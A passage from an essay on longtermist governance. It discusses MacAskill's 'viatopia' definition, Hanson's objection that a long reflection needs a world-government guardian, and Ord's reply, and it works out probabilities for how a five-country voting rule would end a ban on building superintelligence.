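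MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 0 has an expected value of 60 and qualifies. If the worse future is worth −50 instead, the expected value is 40 and the society doesn't qualify.

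This calculation needs a way to value futures, so people with different conceptions of the good could disagree about whether they were living in a viatopia. Dai raised a similar problem in the comments on the essay. He said that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that he sees no way to design debates so that better arguments win without first settling how to judge them. Another reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia, and pointed out that the essay didn't mention concentrated power.

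MacAskill's example of the teenager partly answers Mathers, because people can often recognise that an option is worth keeping before they know whether they will use it. An agency that keeps its separate scores is keeping options open on a small scale. However, the example doesn't help with concentrated power, because whoever keeps the options open may have views about which ones are worth keeping.

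### Hanson's objection to a guardian

Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He observes that many small, related choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too hard to reverse. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would require an authority strong enough to count as a world government. People who grew up under it would get used to a static society and might come to see that society as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might never end. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complained that MacAskill had not considered this risk.

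Ord replied in the discussion of Dai's post that Hanson was attacking a straw man. Ord said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over, and that they wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy.

This reply answers Hanson's claim that a reflection would have to freeze society. People could change their customs, laws and most of their technology as they do now. But someone would still have to stop every country and company from building superintelligence, possibly for thousands of years. If the enforcer had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using its power to impose its own values, the chance of it doing so would be about 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 1,000.

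A shorter reflection would reduce this risk, and MacAskill thinks one might be possible because superintelligent systems could do a lot of thinking quickly. But people would then have to build superintelligence before they had finished reflecting, which Ord hopes to avoid. The guardian in MacAskill's version would rule for less time than in Ord's but have far more powerful tools.

Another possible answer is to spread the guardian's power among several countries, which MacAskill recommends for the development of AGI. The result depends on how many countries must agree before the ban can end. Suppose five countries vote, and each votes to end the ban with probability 0.8 if ending it would be wise and 0.3 if it would be unwise.

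| Votes needed to end the ban | Chance of ending it when that is wise | Chance of ending it when that is unwise |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 16% |
| All five | 33% | 0.2% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out a reckless decision to end the ban, but it lets any one power prolong it, as Hanson feared. Under a simple majority, the ban is much less likely to be prolonged this way but much more likely to end too soon. The figures assume that the five powers judge independently, which allies and trading partners rarely do.

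With an expiry date, a veto could end the reflection instead of prolonging it. If the ban lapsed every 20 years unless all five powers renewed it, any one of them could end the reflection by refusing to renew.
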